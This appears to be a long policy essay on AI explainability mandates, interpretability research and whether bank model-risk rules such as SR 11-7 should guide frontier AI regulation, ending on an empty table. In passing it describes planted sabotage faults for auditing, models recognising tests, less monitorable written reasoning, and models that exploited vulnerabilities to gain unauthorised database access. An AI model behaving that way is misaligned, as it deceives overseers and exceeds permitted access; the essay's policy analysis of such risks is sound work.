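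The method reports an average that hides two opposite effects, even though the average is correct and nobody has lied. A short list of factors with their Shapley values is also easy to read, so it could well satisfy a rule that requires the main reasons for a decision.

A lender could reveal more by telling the applicant what their score would have been with a different postcode. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. Whether an explainability rule exposes or hides the postcode's effect therefore depends on which kind of explanation regulators accept.

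Real models are harder to explain than this one. With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations, so the software tests a sample and estimates the rest. Most models also cannot run with a postcode missing. The software has to fill the gap, usually with values from other applicants, and the choice can change the answer.

### Whether anyone checked the explanations

Some explanations are wrong about the model. Nauta and colleagues describe a check that Adebayo and colleagues invented for heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. Adebayo's team replaced the numbers the model had learned with random ones. A heatmap that reflected the model's reasoning should then have changed completely, but some barely changed. The methods that produced those heatmaps were mostly tracing the edges of objects in the picture, which people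 had mistaken for the model's reasons.

Most researchers who introduced explanation methods did not test them very thoroughly. Of the 312 papers that introduced one, 33 per cent offered only examples that looked convincing, 58 per cent included some quantitative test, and 22 per cent tried the method on users. About 16 papers, fewer than a quarter of those with user studies, involved experts in the relevant field. A later review, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), found that 0.7 per cent of papers from the past decade had people evaluate the explanations. The reviews covered different sets of papers, but neither suggests that researchers usually checked whether their explanations helped anyone.

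A method can do well in user tests while misdescribing the model, because people tend to like simple explanations that match what they already believe. The quantitative tests often had the same fault. Whether an explanation matched people's expectations was one of the properties researchers measured most often, ahead of whether the explanation was true of the model.

Evaluation practice improved between 2016 and 2020, as the share of papers that relied on examples alone fell and the share with quantitative tests rose slightly. The boom in explainability research therefore produced some knowledge about how to catch bad explanations, which may be more useful than many of the explanation methods.

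### Arguments against requiring explanations

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) uses a mathematical model of a market to examine who gains from an explainability mandate. In the model, two companies sell a product that relies on AI, such as loans. Each chooses how much explanation to offer, then the product's quality, then what to charge. Customers differ in how much they will pay for quality and in what they want from an explanation. A policymaker who wants to maximise total welfare sets a level of explanation, from none to full, and either requires it or lets the companies decline.

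Requiring some explanation often made society better off in this model, but requiring full explanation could leave both companies and customers worse off. A voluntary standard or no regulation sometimes did as well as a mandate. A uniform requirement prevents companies from offering different levels of explanation, which can help them appeal to different customers and avoid a price war.

The result depends on strong assumptions: the market has only two companies, explanations cost nothing to produce, and nobody uses them to copy or attack an AI model. Mohammadi and colleagues defend the zero cost by pointing out that good explanation software is now free. But this assumption rules out any effect on research funding, because companies have no reason to pay for research into what they can already get for free. The economic model also treats an explanation mainly as a feature that customers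 enjoy, and leaves out what a regulator might learn from it about discrimination, or an engineer about a dangerous fault. It therefore supports a reasonable warning about requiring the fullest possible explanation in consumer markets, but is little help in judging whether mandates lead to useful science.

Chung and colleagues argue that no current method can explain a deep learning model both completely and understandably. Only the full set of weights describes everything the model does, and people cannot read them. If a complete explanation were readable, a company could use it in place of the model. Any practical explanation therefore leaves something out, and legislators have not specified what it may leave out, or for whom.

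Chung and colleagues expect companies to respond by spending heavily on explanation software "even if such models do not actually improve accuracy or safety". Vendors were already selling products that the group considers half-finished. Governance could then become a "box-ticking" exercise that gives everyone a false sense of security.

Chung and colleagues accept the first half of the funding argument, that law directs money towards explainability, but deny that the money buys the right thing. They use legal and technical reasoning and give no figures for what companies spent. They wrote before the Court of Justice required organisations to explain what they actually did, a ruling that makes it riskier for a company to give a merely plausible explanation. On the other hand, they thought a proposed EU directive on AI liability might become the strongest legal reason to make models explainable.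 The European Commission later withdrew it, so companies that had started preparing for it had less reason to continue.

### Whether demand brings better methods

Defenders of mandates can reply that explanations will be poor at first, but that companies required to explain their decisions will pay for better methods and researchers will eventually supply them. At a panel organised by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT similarly expected AI safety start-ups to multiply once companies see AI's risks as something they have to spend money to fix. There is some precedent in credit, where US duties to give reasons for refusing a loan led Experian and Equifax to work on more explainable models.

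The reply works only if a company gains more from a better explanation than from a cheap one. The old American rule on scrubbers made them cheaper but no better at removing pollution. If regulators accept a list of Shapley values, companies will pay for faster ways to produce such lists. They will pay for explanations that accurately describe the model only if someone checks. In the Austrian case, it took a determined customer, several courts and an expert to establish that the agency's answer made no sense.

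On the same panel, Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard warned policymakers not to require what today's technology could never do. Companies faced with an impossible duty can only ignore it, pretend to meet it or stop using the technology. Lakkaraju recommended closer and more regular contact between governments and academics, so that rules keep up with what is technically possible. This would make rules more realistic, but a rule that demands only what engineers can already do gives them no reason to develop new methods.

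The journalist Ezra Klein proposed a much stronger rule in 2023: developers should have to make a model interpretable before releasing it. They would have to show what happens inside the model, not just give a plausible story about a decision. Such a rule could justify far more spending on research than a duty to explain decisions to rejected loan applicants. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 billion a year. If failing the requirement delayed its release by six months, the developer would lose about $5 billion, so it would make sense to spend a large part of that sum on meeting the requirement.

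Deciding what counts as passing is difficult because there is no agreed test for whether humans understand a model well enough. If regulators demanded complete understanding, the rule would amount to a ban on releasing frontier models. If they accepted a weak test, developers would learn to pass it, as with the scrubbers. A rule about release would also leave developers free to use an uninterpretable model internally.

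A narrower requirement might avoid some of these problems. Regulators could plant a known fault in a model, such as a hidden instruction to sabotage certain kinds of code, and require the developer's interpretability team to find it without being told what it was. They could make the faults harder to find each year. Success would not prove that the team could find a fault that arose by accident, but the developer could not pass just by telling a convincing story. The rule would reward the skill regulators want without requiring anyone to define complete understanding.

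### Where research on frontier models came from

Research on how large models work internally has a different history from most work on explaining decisions. Much of the best-known research comes from a group around Chris Olah, who studied neural networks at Google and then at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. The group began with image classifiers and traced, for example, how parts that detected wheels and windows fed into a part that detected cars.

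Language models were harder to interpret, because a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to break down the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures. When the researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge constantly, which was good evidence that the model used this feature.

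A year later, Anthropic's researchers traced how a newer model added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it wrongly described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. At the MIT panel, Lakkaraju described this as a general problem. Models' explanations of themselves look plausible but usually don't capture what is happening underneath, and Lakkaraju's group was finding this harder to fix than expected.

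The GDPR had no visible influence on this research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which paid for it, had commercial reasons to understand their products, and some of their researchers were worried about losing control of advanced AI. The companies were not trying to explain automated decisions such as loan refusals.

DARPA has a better claim to have helped. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues found where a language model stored particular facts and edited them, making it, for instance, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They acknowledged support from DARPA's Explainable AI programme and from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about advanced AI. A public programme that began before anyone had built a large language model therefore helped pay for an influential early study of one. Supporters of the funding channel hope for this kind of effect, though it came from a grant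 and not a legal duty. We also can't tell how much DARPA's money added, since Open Philanthropy might have paid for the whole study.

The wider boom may also have contributed researchers. Lakkaraju began working on interpretability about a decade ago, when the term mostly meant building models out of readable rules, and now studies large language models. If many researchers followed the same path, some of those who now study frontier AI may have trained on work prompted by the demand for explainable lending and hiring models. Surveying today's interpretability researchers about their earlier work and funding could test this, and would be much easier than tracing the influence of individual papers.

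Older post-hoc methods that treat a model as a sealed box may also be useful. An engineer at the UK's AI Security Institute told the MIT panel that the institute almost always tested models before release without access to their inner workings. Hadfield-Menell co-wrote a paper arguing that a rigorous audit requires such access. Lakkaraju suggested that outside testers, who often lack it, could use post-hoc methods to form theories about a model's behaviour, which someone with full access could then check. This role is modest and depends on someone doing that check.

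Developers still do not understand frontier models well enough to rely on interpretability alone. In 2025, Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. That same year, researchers at Google DeepMind found that breaking down a model's activity into features was worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler technique, and they gave that work a lower priority. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the reasoning that models write out as they work is becoming a less reliable guide to their behaviour, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

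The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act let the AI Office order some frontier developers to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them. This power covers systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both, such as the leading companies' own chatbots. The AI Office could have its own experts test a developer's explanation against the system itself, whereas a rejected borrower can rarely check whether an explanation is true. Such testing would give developers a much better reason to pay for research into finding correct explanations.

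## Whether rules for AI in finance carry over to frontier AI

Bank examiners have inspected banks' models for decades, much as the AI Office's experts can now test the explanations some frontier developers give. Finance is therefore the best test of whether early AI rules set precedents for later ones. The rules on bank models and loan refusals are strong candidates for copying because they are old, detailed and familiar to many people who apply them.

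### Why finance regulated models early

Banks used statistical models long before most industries did, and when such a model is wrong, the bank loses a measurable amount of money. Governments care about those losses because they insure deposits and sometimes rescue banks. Governments also already employed examiners with a legal right to inspect a bank's records, so they did not need a new agency to start asking about models.

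Capital rules gave regulators another reason to want banks to understand their models. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses. International standards let some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold less capital and earn higher returns, so the bank has a motive to trust it. The Basel Committee, which writes these standards, warned in 2001 against relying on a "black box" that a bank's own staff did not understand (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, *Managing explanations*, 2025).

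US regulators published guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and on checking models in 2000. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, covered the whole subject in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. It became the best-known statement of model risk management, the practice by which banks list, test, independently check and monitor the models they rely on. The guidance covers the risk that a model contains errors and the risk that a bank uses a sound model for something it was not built to do.

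Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who have a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and the power to get them fixed. All three are necessary. An analyst who finds a serious fault but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge, and neither does a senior manager who can stop the launch but doesn't understand the mathematics.

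### One loan model, from development to refusal

Suppose a bank builds a model from the records of 200,000 past loans to predict whether an applicant will default. Under SR 11-7, the developers write down what the model is for, why they chose their method and where the data might be misleading. If nearly all the past borrowers owned homes, the developers should warn that predictions about renters are less reliable. The bank also adds the model to its inventory, a list of all its models. The bank can use the inventory to find, say, five models that depend on the same forecast of house prices and would fail if that forecast were wrong.

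Next, validators who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval examine the reasoning behind it, test it with extreme inputs, and compare its predictions with those of other models. If they find serious faults, the bank should reject the model or use it only within tight limits. If there is too little data to test the model properly, the bank should tell its users and add other safeguards.

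Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happens. Suppose it predicts that 4 per cent of 10,000 new borrowers, or 400 people, will default. If the prediction were right and defaults were independent, the number would fall between about 360 and 440 about 95 per cent of the time. If 520 people default, something is probably wrong with the model, although a recession can also push many borrowers into default at once. The bank should also record how often loan officers overrule the model. If the officers' decisions regularly turn out better than the model's predictions, the model probably needs revising.

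Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders that refuse someone to give specific reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. "Your debts are too high for your income" is an acceptable reason, but "your score was too low" is not, because the applicant can't learn from it what to change. This duty began when scoring methods were simple, and it still applies when lenders use machine learning, which makes it harder to meet. As Matt Mittelsteadt explained in *FinRegRant #5*, a Mercatus Center podcast on financial regulation, people used to choose the warning signs that a lender looked for, but a machine learning system finds its own, and people may not be able to see what they are.

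In Singapore, the applicant would have weaker rights but more ways to object. In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). Under these principles, financial firms should let people ask about AI-driven decisions that affect them, appeal against them and request a review.

The EU's AI Act classes assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI, except when the AI is used to detect fraud. From December 2027, suppliers of new systems for this purpose must manage risks, check data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties add to the EU's rules on explaining decisions. The Act also lets banks meet most of its quality-management requirements by following the governance rules in existing financial law. EU legislators therefore built on financial regulation, but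 only for financial institutions.

SR 11-7 mainly protected banks from their own models, while refusal notices protect applicants. A bank can provide either protection without the other. For example, it can predict defaults accurately and still treat applicants unfairly. Anyone applying financial rules to frontier AI therefore has to choose which of these problems to solve.

### The same steps for a general-purpose model

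Copying SR 11-7's definition of a model into a frontier AI law would be a mistake. The definition covers methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates", such as the probability that a borrower will default. Chatbots that draft contracts and AI agents that edit software produce no such estimates. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and OCC left less quantitative methods outside the guidance, though they asked banks to control those rigorously too.

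The purpose of a general-purpose model is also harder to state, because customers find thousands of uses for it after its release, while a loan model has one job. A company that uses the model to answer its own customers' questions can say what the model should and should not do in that role, but the developer cannot do this for every customer. The developer can instead test for abilities that would be dangerous in almost any setting, such as helping someone make a pathogen. Unlike validation of a loan model, which checks how well the model does its job, these tests check what the model could do.

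The requirement to keep a model inventory would carry over almost unchanged. A frontier developer would list all its models, including those it uses only internally, and record who can use each one and which tools it can operate. This would fill a gap in rules that apply only when a company releases a model, since a supervisor cannot ask about a model it does not know exists.

Independent validation could also carry over, but giving validators the right incentives would be hard. Staff at AI companies often own shares in their employer, so a tester whose findings delay a profitable launch may lose money. SR 11-7 recommends linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. A frontier developer could do the same and have its validators report directly to the board. Outside testers would have less to lose from a delay, but they often lack access to the model's inner workings.

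Monitoring would require deciding what counts as a new model. Under SR 11-7, a bank has to validate any material change. Frontier developers often change a model's instructions, safety filters and tools, and each change can affect its behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Testers could not keep up if every change required full validation, but exempting all changes would let a developer pass a test and then quietly give the model new capabilities.

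Refusal notices have no obvious counterpart for frontier AI. They help one person understand and contest one decision, while the worst dangers of frontier AI would affect many people who had never applied for anything. A frontier developer could give a regulator its reasons for deciding that a model was safe to release, which might be useful but would have little in common with a refusal notice.

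The AI Act shows the limits of applying a sector rule more broadly. Its credit scoring duties depend on what a system is for. When general-purpose models became important, EU legislators wrote separate duties for them instead of extending the credit scoring ones. The new duties depend on a model's capabilities and the computation used to train it.

### What financial regulators say about language models

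In a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that only a few national authorities had guidance on model risk. They reviewed documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Most of these documents did not mention explainability, but they set requirements that are impossible to meet without it. For instance, a board cannot challenge a model's reasoning if nobody can explain that reasoning to it.

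These rules are hard to apply to large language models. The models have billions of parameters and can answer the same question differently each time, and banks usually buy them from companies that reveal little about the training data. In a British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half the financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. The Emirati standards treat any outside model that a firm does not fully understand as unfit for purpose, which, taken literally, would rule out every leading language model.

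Regulators ask for closer scrutiny of models that are complex or that banks use for important decisions. They therefore demand the most explanation for complex models, which are the hardest to explain, and the problem is worst when banks use those models for important decisions.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a limited waiver. A bank could use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it clearly performed much better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to test whether the model's answers were stable, monitor them, keep people involved, and be ready to stop using the model quickly. This is sensible for a loan model, because the bank can measure how much better its predictions are. It is more dangerous for a frontier model, because better performance can itself increase the risk. For example, an unusual ability to find software vulnerabilities would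 strengthen the case for exempting a model from rules meant to contain that ability.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest that banks could use complex models to calculate their capital if regulators set a stricter floor. If the standard method requires £100 million of capital and the floor is 80 per cent, the bank must hold at least £80 million, however safe its model makes its loans look. The regulator doesn't need to know whether the model is right, because the floor limits the damage if it is wrong. This may be more useful for frontier AI than any explanation technique. A similar rule could bar an AI agent from making payments above a certain size or changing its own safety controls, whatever its test results.

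Singapore tried to extend its existing approach to newer AI systems. In November 2025, its Monetary Authority proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions that would cover generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, judge how much harm each use could do, and apply controls in proportion.

US regulators did the opposite in April 2026, when they replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring and inventories, but excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management makes a bank unsafe or leads it to break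 the law. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time, and said the regulators planned to ask banks about their use of generative AI and agents.

The revision also corrected practices that went beyond the old text. SR 11-7 asked banks to review each model at least once a year, but the review could simply confirm that earlier checks were still good enough. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC later had to tell community banks they did not need to validate their models annually. A frontier AI law based on banking practice might therefore have included an annual validation requirement that bank regulators never wrote.

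By June, without waiting for new guidance on generative AI, examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79 per cent of US banks published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Six people told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes that banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

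In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. Examiners are to consider how sophisticated a system is, what could happen if it fails and how much power the bank has given it. A simple program that can make payments may therefore be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that examiners may draw on model risk principles but adapt them to systems that change often and give varying answers. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

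The OCC documents this borrowing by citing its own guidance on older models and describing the framework as a supplement to existing practice. It took only about seven months to extend parts of that practice to the systems the April guidance had left out. However, the extension happened inside banking, with the same regulator and supervised companies. It also took the form of advice to examiners, which suggests that trained staff and working routines adapted more easily than the formal guidance did.

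Banks might still influence frontier developers as customers. If examiners expect a bank to understand the models it buys, the bank has to ask the supplier for test results and technical records. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly meets this need, because it includes a form on which developers document their models. If so, a rule for AI developers is helping banks comply with financial rules, which is the reverse of the precedent channel, where financial rules shape the rules for AI developers.

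### Supervising AI companies like banks

Dean Ball has made the most explicit case for using bank supervision as a model for frontier AI. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it "quite analogous to what we might need", though he added that one shouldn't say so, because banks are heavily regulated. Drug regulators approve a product that then stays the same, but AI products change all the time, so Ball would supervise how the company manages risk. He would also decide which companies to cover by their spending on research and development, which they already record carefully for tax purposes, rather than by the computation used to train a model.

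Ball particularly wants to borrow the "matter requiring attention", a private warning from a bank examiner about something that may be legal but could become a serious problem, with a date for checking progress. It would suit frontier AI, where a supervisor may notice a worrying practice years before a legislature could ban it. Ball would have several private supervisors issue these warnings. He based this on a proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and said he was about 65 to 70 per cent happy with it.

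Supervisors' warnings do not guarantee that a firm will fix its problems. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time. An AI supervisor would probably have even less leverage. Banks have good reason to care what their examiners think because they need a licence, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while frontier developers don't need anything comparable from a supervisor unless a law changes that.

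US regulators have also made these warnings harder to issue. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to reverse recent policies that raised the bar for criticising banks, because those policies could hinder oversight of AI-related risks. An AI law that referred only to current banking practice would therefore adopt a weaker tool than the one Ball described in 2025, and that tool might change whenever bank regulators changed their policies.

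Having several supervisors could also let companies choose the most lenient one. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator with a reputation for leniency. Countrywide was close to failure within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. Private supervisors that depended on AI companies for their income would have an even stronger motive to be lenient. Ball proposes that the government audit the supervisors, which might prevent this, but the auditors would need enough expertise to recognise a poor inspection.

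Ball calls his proposal "macroprudential" supervision, which in finance means watching for dangers to the system as a whole, such as many banks making the same risky loans. But most of what he describes is inspection of individual companies, which bank regulators call microprudential. Frontier AI may need both kinds of supervision. If thousands of businesses rely on one model, a fault that looks minor in each could disrupt them all at once, and inspecting them separately might not reveal it.

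### Borrowing and resemblance

Ball names the banking practice he wants to copy, but his proposal has no legal force. It is less certain that other ideas resembling banking practices came from banking.

Banks commonly organise risk management into "three lines of defence". The staff who take risks manage them, a separate risk team challenges those staff, and internal auditors check whether the system works. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2023 that AI companies adopt this structure. The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, asks developers to assign similar roles. The similarity alone does not show that its drafters copied banks, because many industries use the same structure and a general risk management textbook would have led to the same result.

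Customer checks have a clearer link to banking. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should run "know your customer" checks, an idea they said they took from banks. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers through a "customer identification program". US rules already used that name for identity checks at banks, which is probably not a coincidence. A passport and a few records often help a bank find out where money comes from, but a computing provider wants to know what a customer is training, which the customer's identity may not reveal.

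Proposals to license frontier developers resemble bank licensing, but governments also license pharmacies, airlines and nuclear power stations. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners at the largest banks, but American nuclear plants also have resident inspectors. Without a citation or an account from the drafters, nobody can tell which industry, if any, was the model.

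New York has a more direct institutional link between financial regulation and frontier AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier developers, in December 2025. The plan at the time was to put the law's oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department could apply its examiners' habits to overseeing AI developers even if none of the law's wording came from banking rules.

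Financial licences can also mislead customers about what a regulator oversees. London Capital & Finance, a British company, had permission from the Financial Conduct Authority to carry out certain regulated activities. It advertised this status while selling bonds that the authority did not regulate. Many bondholders took the authority's name as a sign that their investment was safe. When the company collapsed in 2019, about 11,600 people held bonds worth some £237 million.

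Something similar could happen with frontier AI. Suppose a government licenses a developer after checking its precautions against biological weapons, and the developer then advertises itself as "government licensed" while selling an AI financial adviser that no official has examined. Customers might trust the adviser more than if the licence did not exist. A law could reduce this danger by requiring developers to state exactly what a licence covers wherever they mention it. Regulators would have to enforce that rule even for products they otherwise had no power over.

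### Capital and loss records

The most serious objection to the bank comparison is that bank supervision depends on numbers that frontier AI lacks. A bank with capital worth 8 per cent of its assets can lose 5 per cent of those assets and survive. A frontier developer could set money aside for lawsuits, but no reserve could undo a pandemic that its model had helped someone start. Regulators also have no agreed ratio for measuring how close a developer is to disaster.

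Banks have decades of records on which borrowers defaulted, but nobody has records of catastrophes caused by frontier models, and testing cannot easily make up for this. If a model does something seriously dangerous once in a million requests, evaluators who try 10,000 requests have a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need about three million requests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million. Even that figure holds only if the test requests resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way during testing. The second condition may fail for a language model, which, unlike a loan model, can sometimes recognise a test.

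By the same arithmetic, the lack of records is less serious for common failures. If people send the model 100 million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day, and a developer that looks for these failures will soon have plenty of data. Records will still be lacking for a disaster that may happen only once. Banks have a milder version of this problem, since some of their forecasts take years to check. SR 11-7 recommends early warning measures and shorter-term checks in the meantime. For frontier AI, these might include tracking attempts to get around security controls, including failed ones.

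Supporters of the comparison can also reply that many of the routines in SR 11-7 do not need loss data. A company can list its models, have someone other than the developer look for faults, and give that person the power to delay a launch, all without knowing how often the models fail. SR 11-7 also covers models that a bank cannot properly validate because data are scarce, and recommends safeguards to compensate. This reply is convincing for inventories, independent review and limits on use, but not for back-testing or capital requirements, which need a record of outcomes or a way to estimate losses.

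Even the routines that carry over can fail. In 2012, the year after regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on complicated credit trades. Earlier that year, the bank's independent internal reviewers had approved a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of those trades, although it relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. The traders wanted the new model because the old one showed that they were exceeding their risk limits, and the reviewers did not challenge the model effectively. The losses exposed the failure within months. At a frontier developer, a weak review might go unnoticed for years if nothing went wrong in that time.

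### How to trace a borrowed rule

Researchers could find out how much frontier AI rules draw on financial rules by comparing the texts. They would collect laws, bills, codes of practice and company safety policies, including early drafts, and search them for citations of financial rules. They would also look for distinctive phrases, since a common one such as "independent review" would be almost no evidence of borrowing. "Effective challenge" in a frontier AI law would be good evidence, because few people outside banking use the term.

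Researchers would also need to compare frontier AI laws with rules from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and computer security. Suppose that 12 of the 40 duties in a frontier AI law resemble duties on banks, but 11 of those 12 also appear in aviation rules. Only the remaining duty would then suggest influence from finance in particular.

Drafters could fill in what the texts leave out. Researchers could ask them which documents they had open when they wrote a clause, and check the answers against emails and meeting records where freedom of information laws allow. They could also ask what the drafters would have written if SR 11-7 had never existed. People are not very reliable on such questions, but a drafter who remembers rejecting an aviation rule in favour of a banking one would give useful evidence that the banking rule changed the text.

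If a law requires "independent validation" but lets the developer dismiss any validator who reports a problem, validators lack the power that made the practice work in finance. Researchers should therefore record who chooses the validators, what they can see, and whether they can stop a launch.

Staff records might reveal influence that does not appear in any legal text. The New York office would make a good case study. Researchers could count how many of its staff come from bank supervision and how many from AI laboratories or other fields, then compare the office's first examination manual with the department's manuals for banks. If former bank examiners write most of the manual and reuse their old procedures, finance will have shaped the supervision of frontier AI even if the RAISE Act never mentions banks.

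## Whether early AI rules last and get copied

Supporters of early rules expect them either to stay in force until advanced AI arrives or to leave wording that later lawmakers reuse. General AI laws are too new for anyone to know how long they will last, since the EU adopted its AI Act only in 2024. The best evidence on how long policies survive comes from votes on other subjects, some held more than a century ago.

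### Laws that barely passed

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected the histories of more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided in close referendums since 1900. Each result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent. The policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed were probably similar to begin with, so any large difference between them decades later is probably due to passage itself.

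A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed were also in force, because their supporters had won later. So about 40 of every 100 narrow victories still made a difference after a century. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades, and very slowly after that.

Losing campaigns catch up partly by trying again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied local votes on land conservation in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*. Places where a proposal barely failed later held an average of about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed.

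According to Pierson's theory of path dependence, a policy persists because it creates supporters, such as auditors who earn their living from it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies built their own support or changed people's minds. The data best fitted the explanation that people stopped thinking about the subject after the vote, so nobody reopened it. Policies likely to attract more interest later were less persistent. Public attention to AI has grown, which is a bad sign for the survival of AI laws, good or bad.

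The study has other limits as a guide to AI. Smaller samples of congressional laws and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern, but proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Proposals with more than 55 per cent support were more likely to pass eventually even if they failed at first, and for them the effect of passing the first time was about a quarter smaller after a century. Freitas-Groff also recorded whether some version of a policy was still in place, not whether it still achieved anything, and a technical rule can stay in force long after the technology it covers has changed.

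The best-known early AI rules have not lasted well. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI less than fifteen months after it was issued, Colorado replaced its statute, and the EU amended its AI Act. But these rules are well known partly because people fought over them. American states have passed many narrow AI laws that hardly anyone discusses, and Freitas-Groff's results suggest that these are the most likely to survive.

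### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

Some supporters of weak AI laws value them mainly because they hope stronger ones will follow. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a 2026 forum post, looks for evidence that this happens and finds the research inconclusive. Its author, who wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, could think of some weak regulations that were followed by stronger ones and others that were not. Where stronger ones did follow, a change in public attitudes might have caused both.

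The most rigorous research the author found was a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues of the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. The evidence was mixed, and some of it suggested the opposite. This evidence is also a weak guide to legislation, since a person deciding whether to do a favour need not consider lobbyists, party leaders or the next election.

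The opposite effect is regulation fatigue, in which politicians ask why they need more rules when they already have some. The post finds no clear evidence for that either. It does describe a way weak rules could help that doesn't depend on psychology. If companies have to publish safety tests and the law protects whistleblowers, frightening behaviour by a model is more likely to become public, and governments may then act. The post also notes that requiring companies to follow whatever safety plans they publish could give them a reason to promise very little.

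California looks like a case of a weak rule leading to a stronger one. SB 53 mostly requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks. Just over a year after the governor signed it, his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). But AI had also become more alarming by then. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, notes that models had exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Those incidents might have led to the same announcement without SB 53. The law would deserve some of the credit if officials had learned of them through its reporting rules.

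California's AI law seems to have held back a stronger one in New York. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California enacted SB 53 that September. In December, Governor Hochul signed the New York bill on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, while California generally allows 15 days. SB 53 gave anyone who wanted a weaker law a finished text to cite, but without it Hochul might have vetoed the bill or demanded other cuts, so we can't be sure that California's example made New York's law weaker.

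### How a number spread

Compute thresholds are the clearest case of copying in AI law, because a number is easy to trace. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the order was aimed at future models.

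The 10²⁶ figure was meant to be temporary. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to update that definition regularly, and the figure applied only until the first definition was issued. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the department had not finished its rules, but the figure was already in use elsewhere.

| Rule | Training computation | Other conditions | Who can change the number |
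|---|---|---|---|
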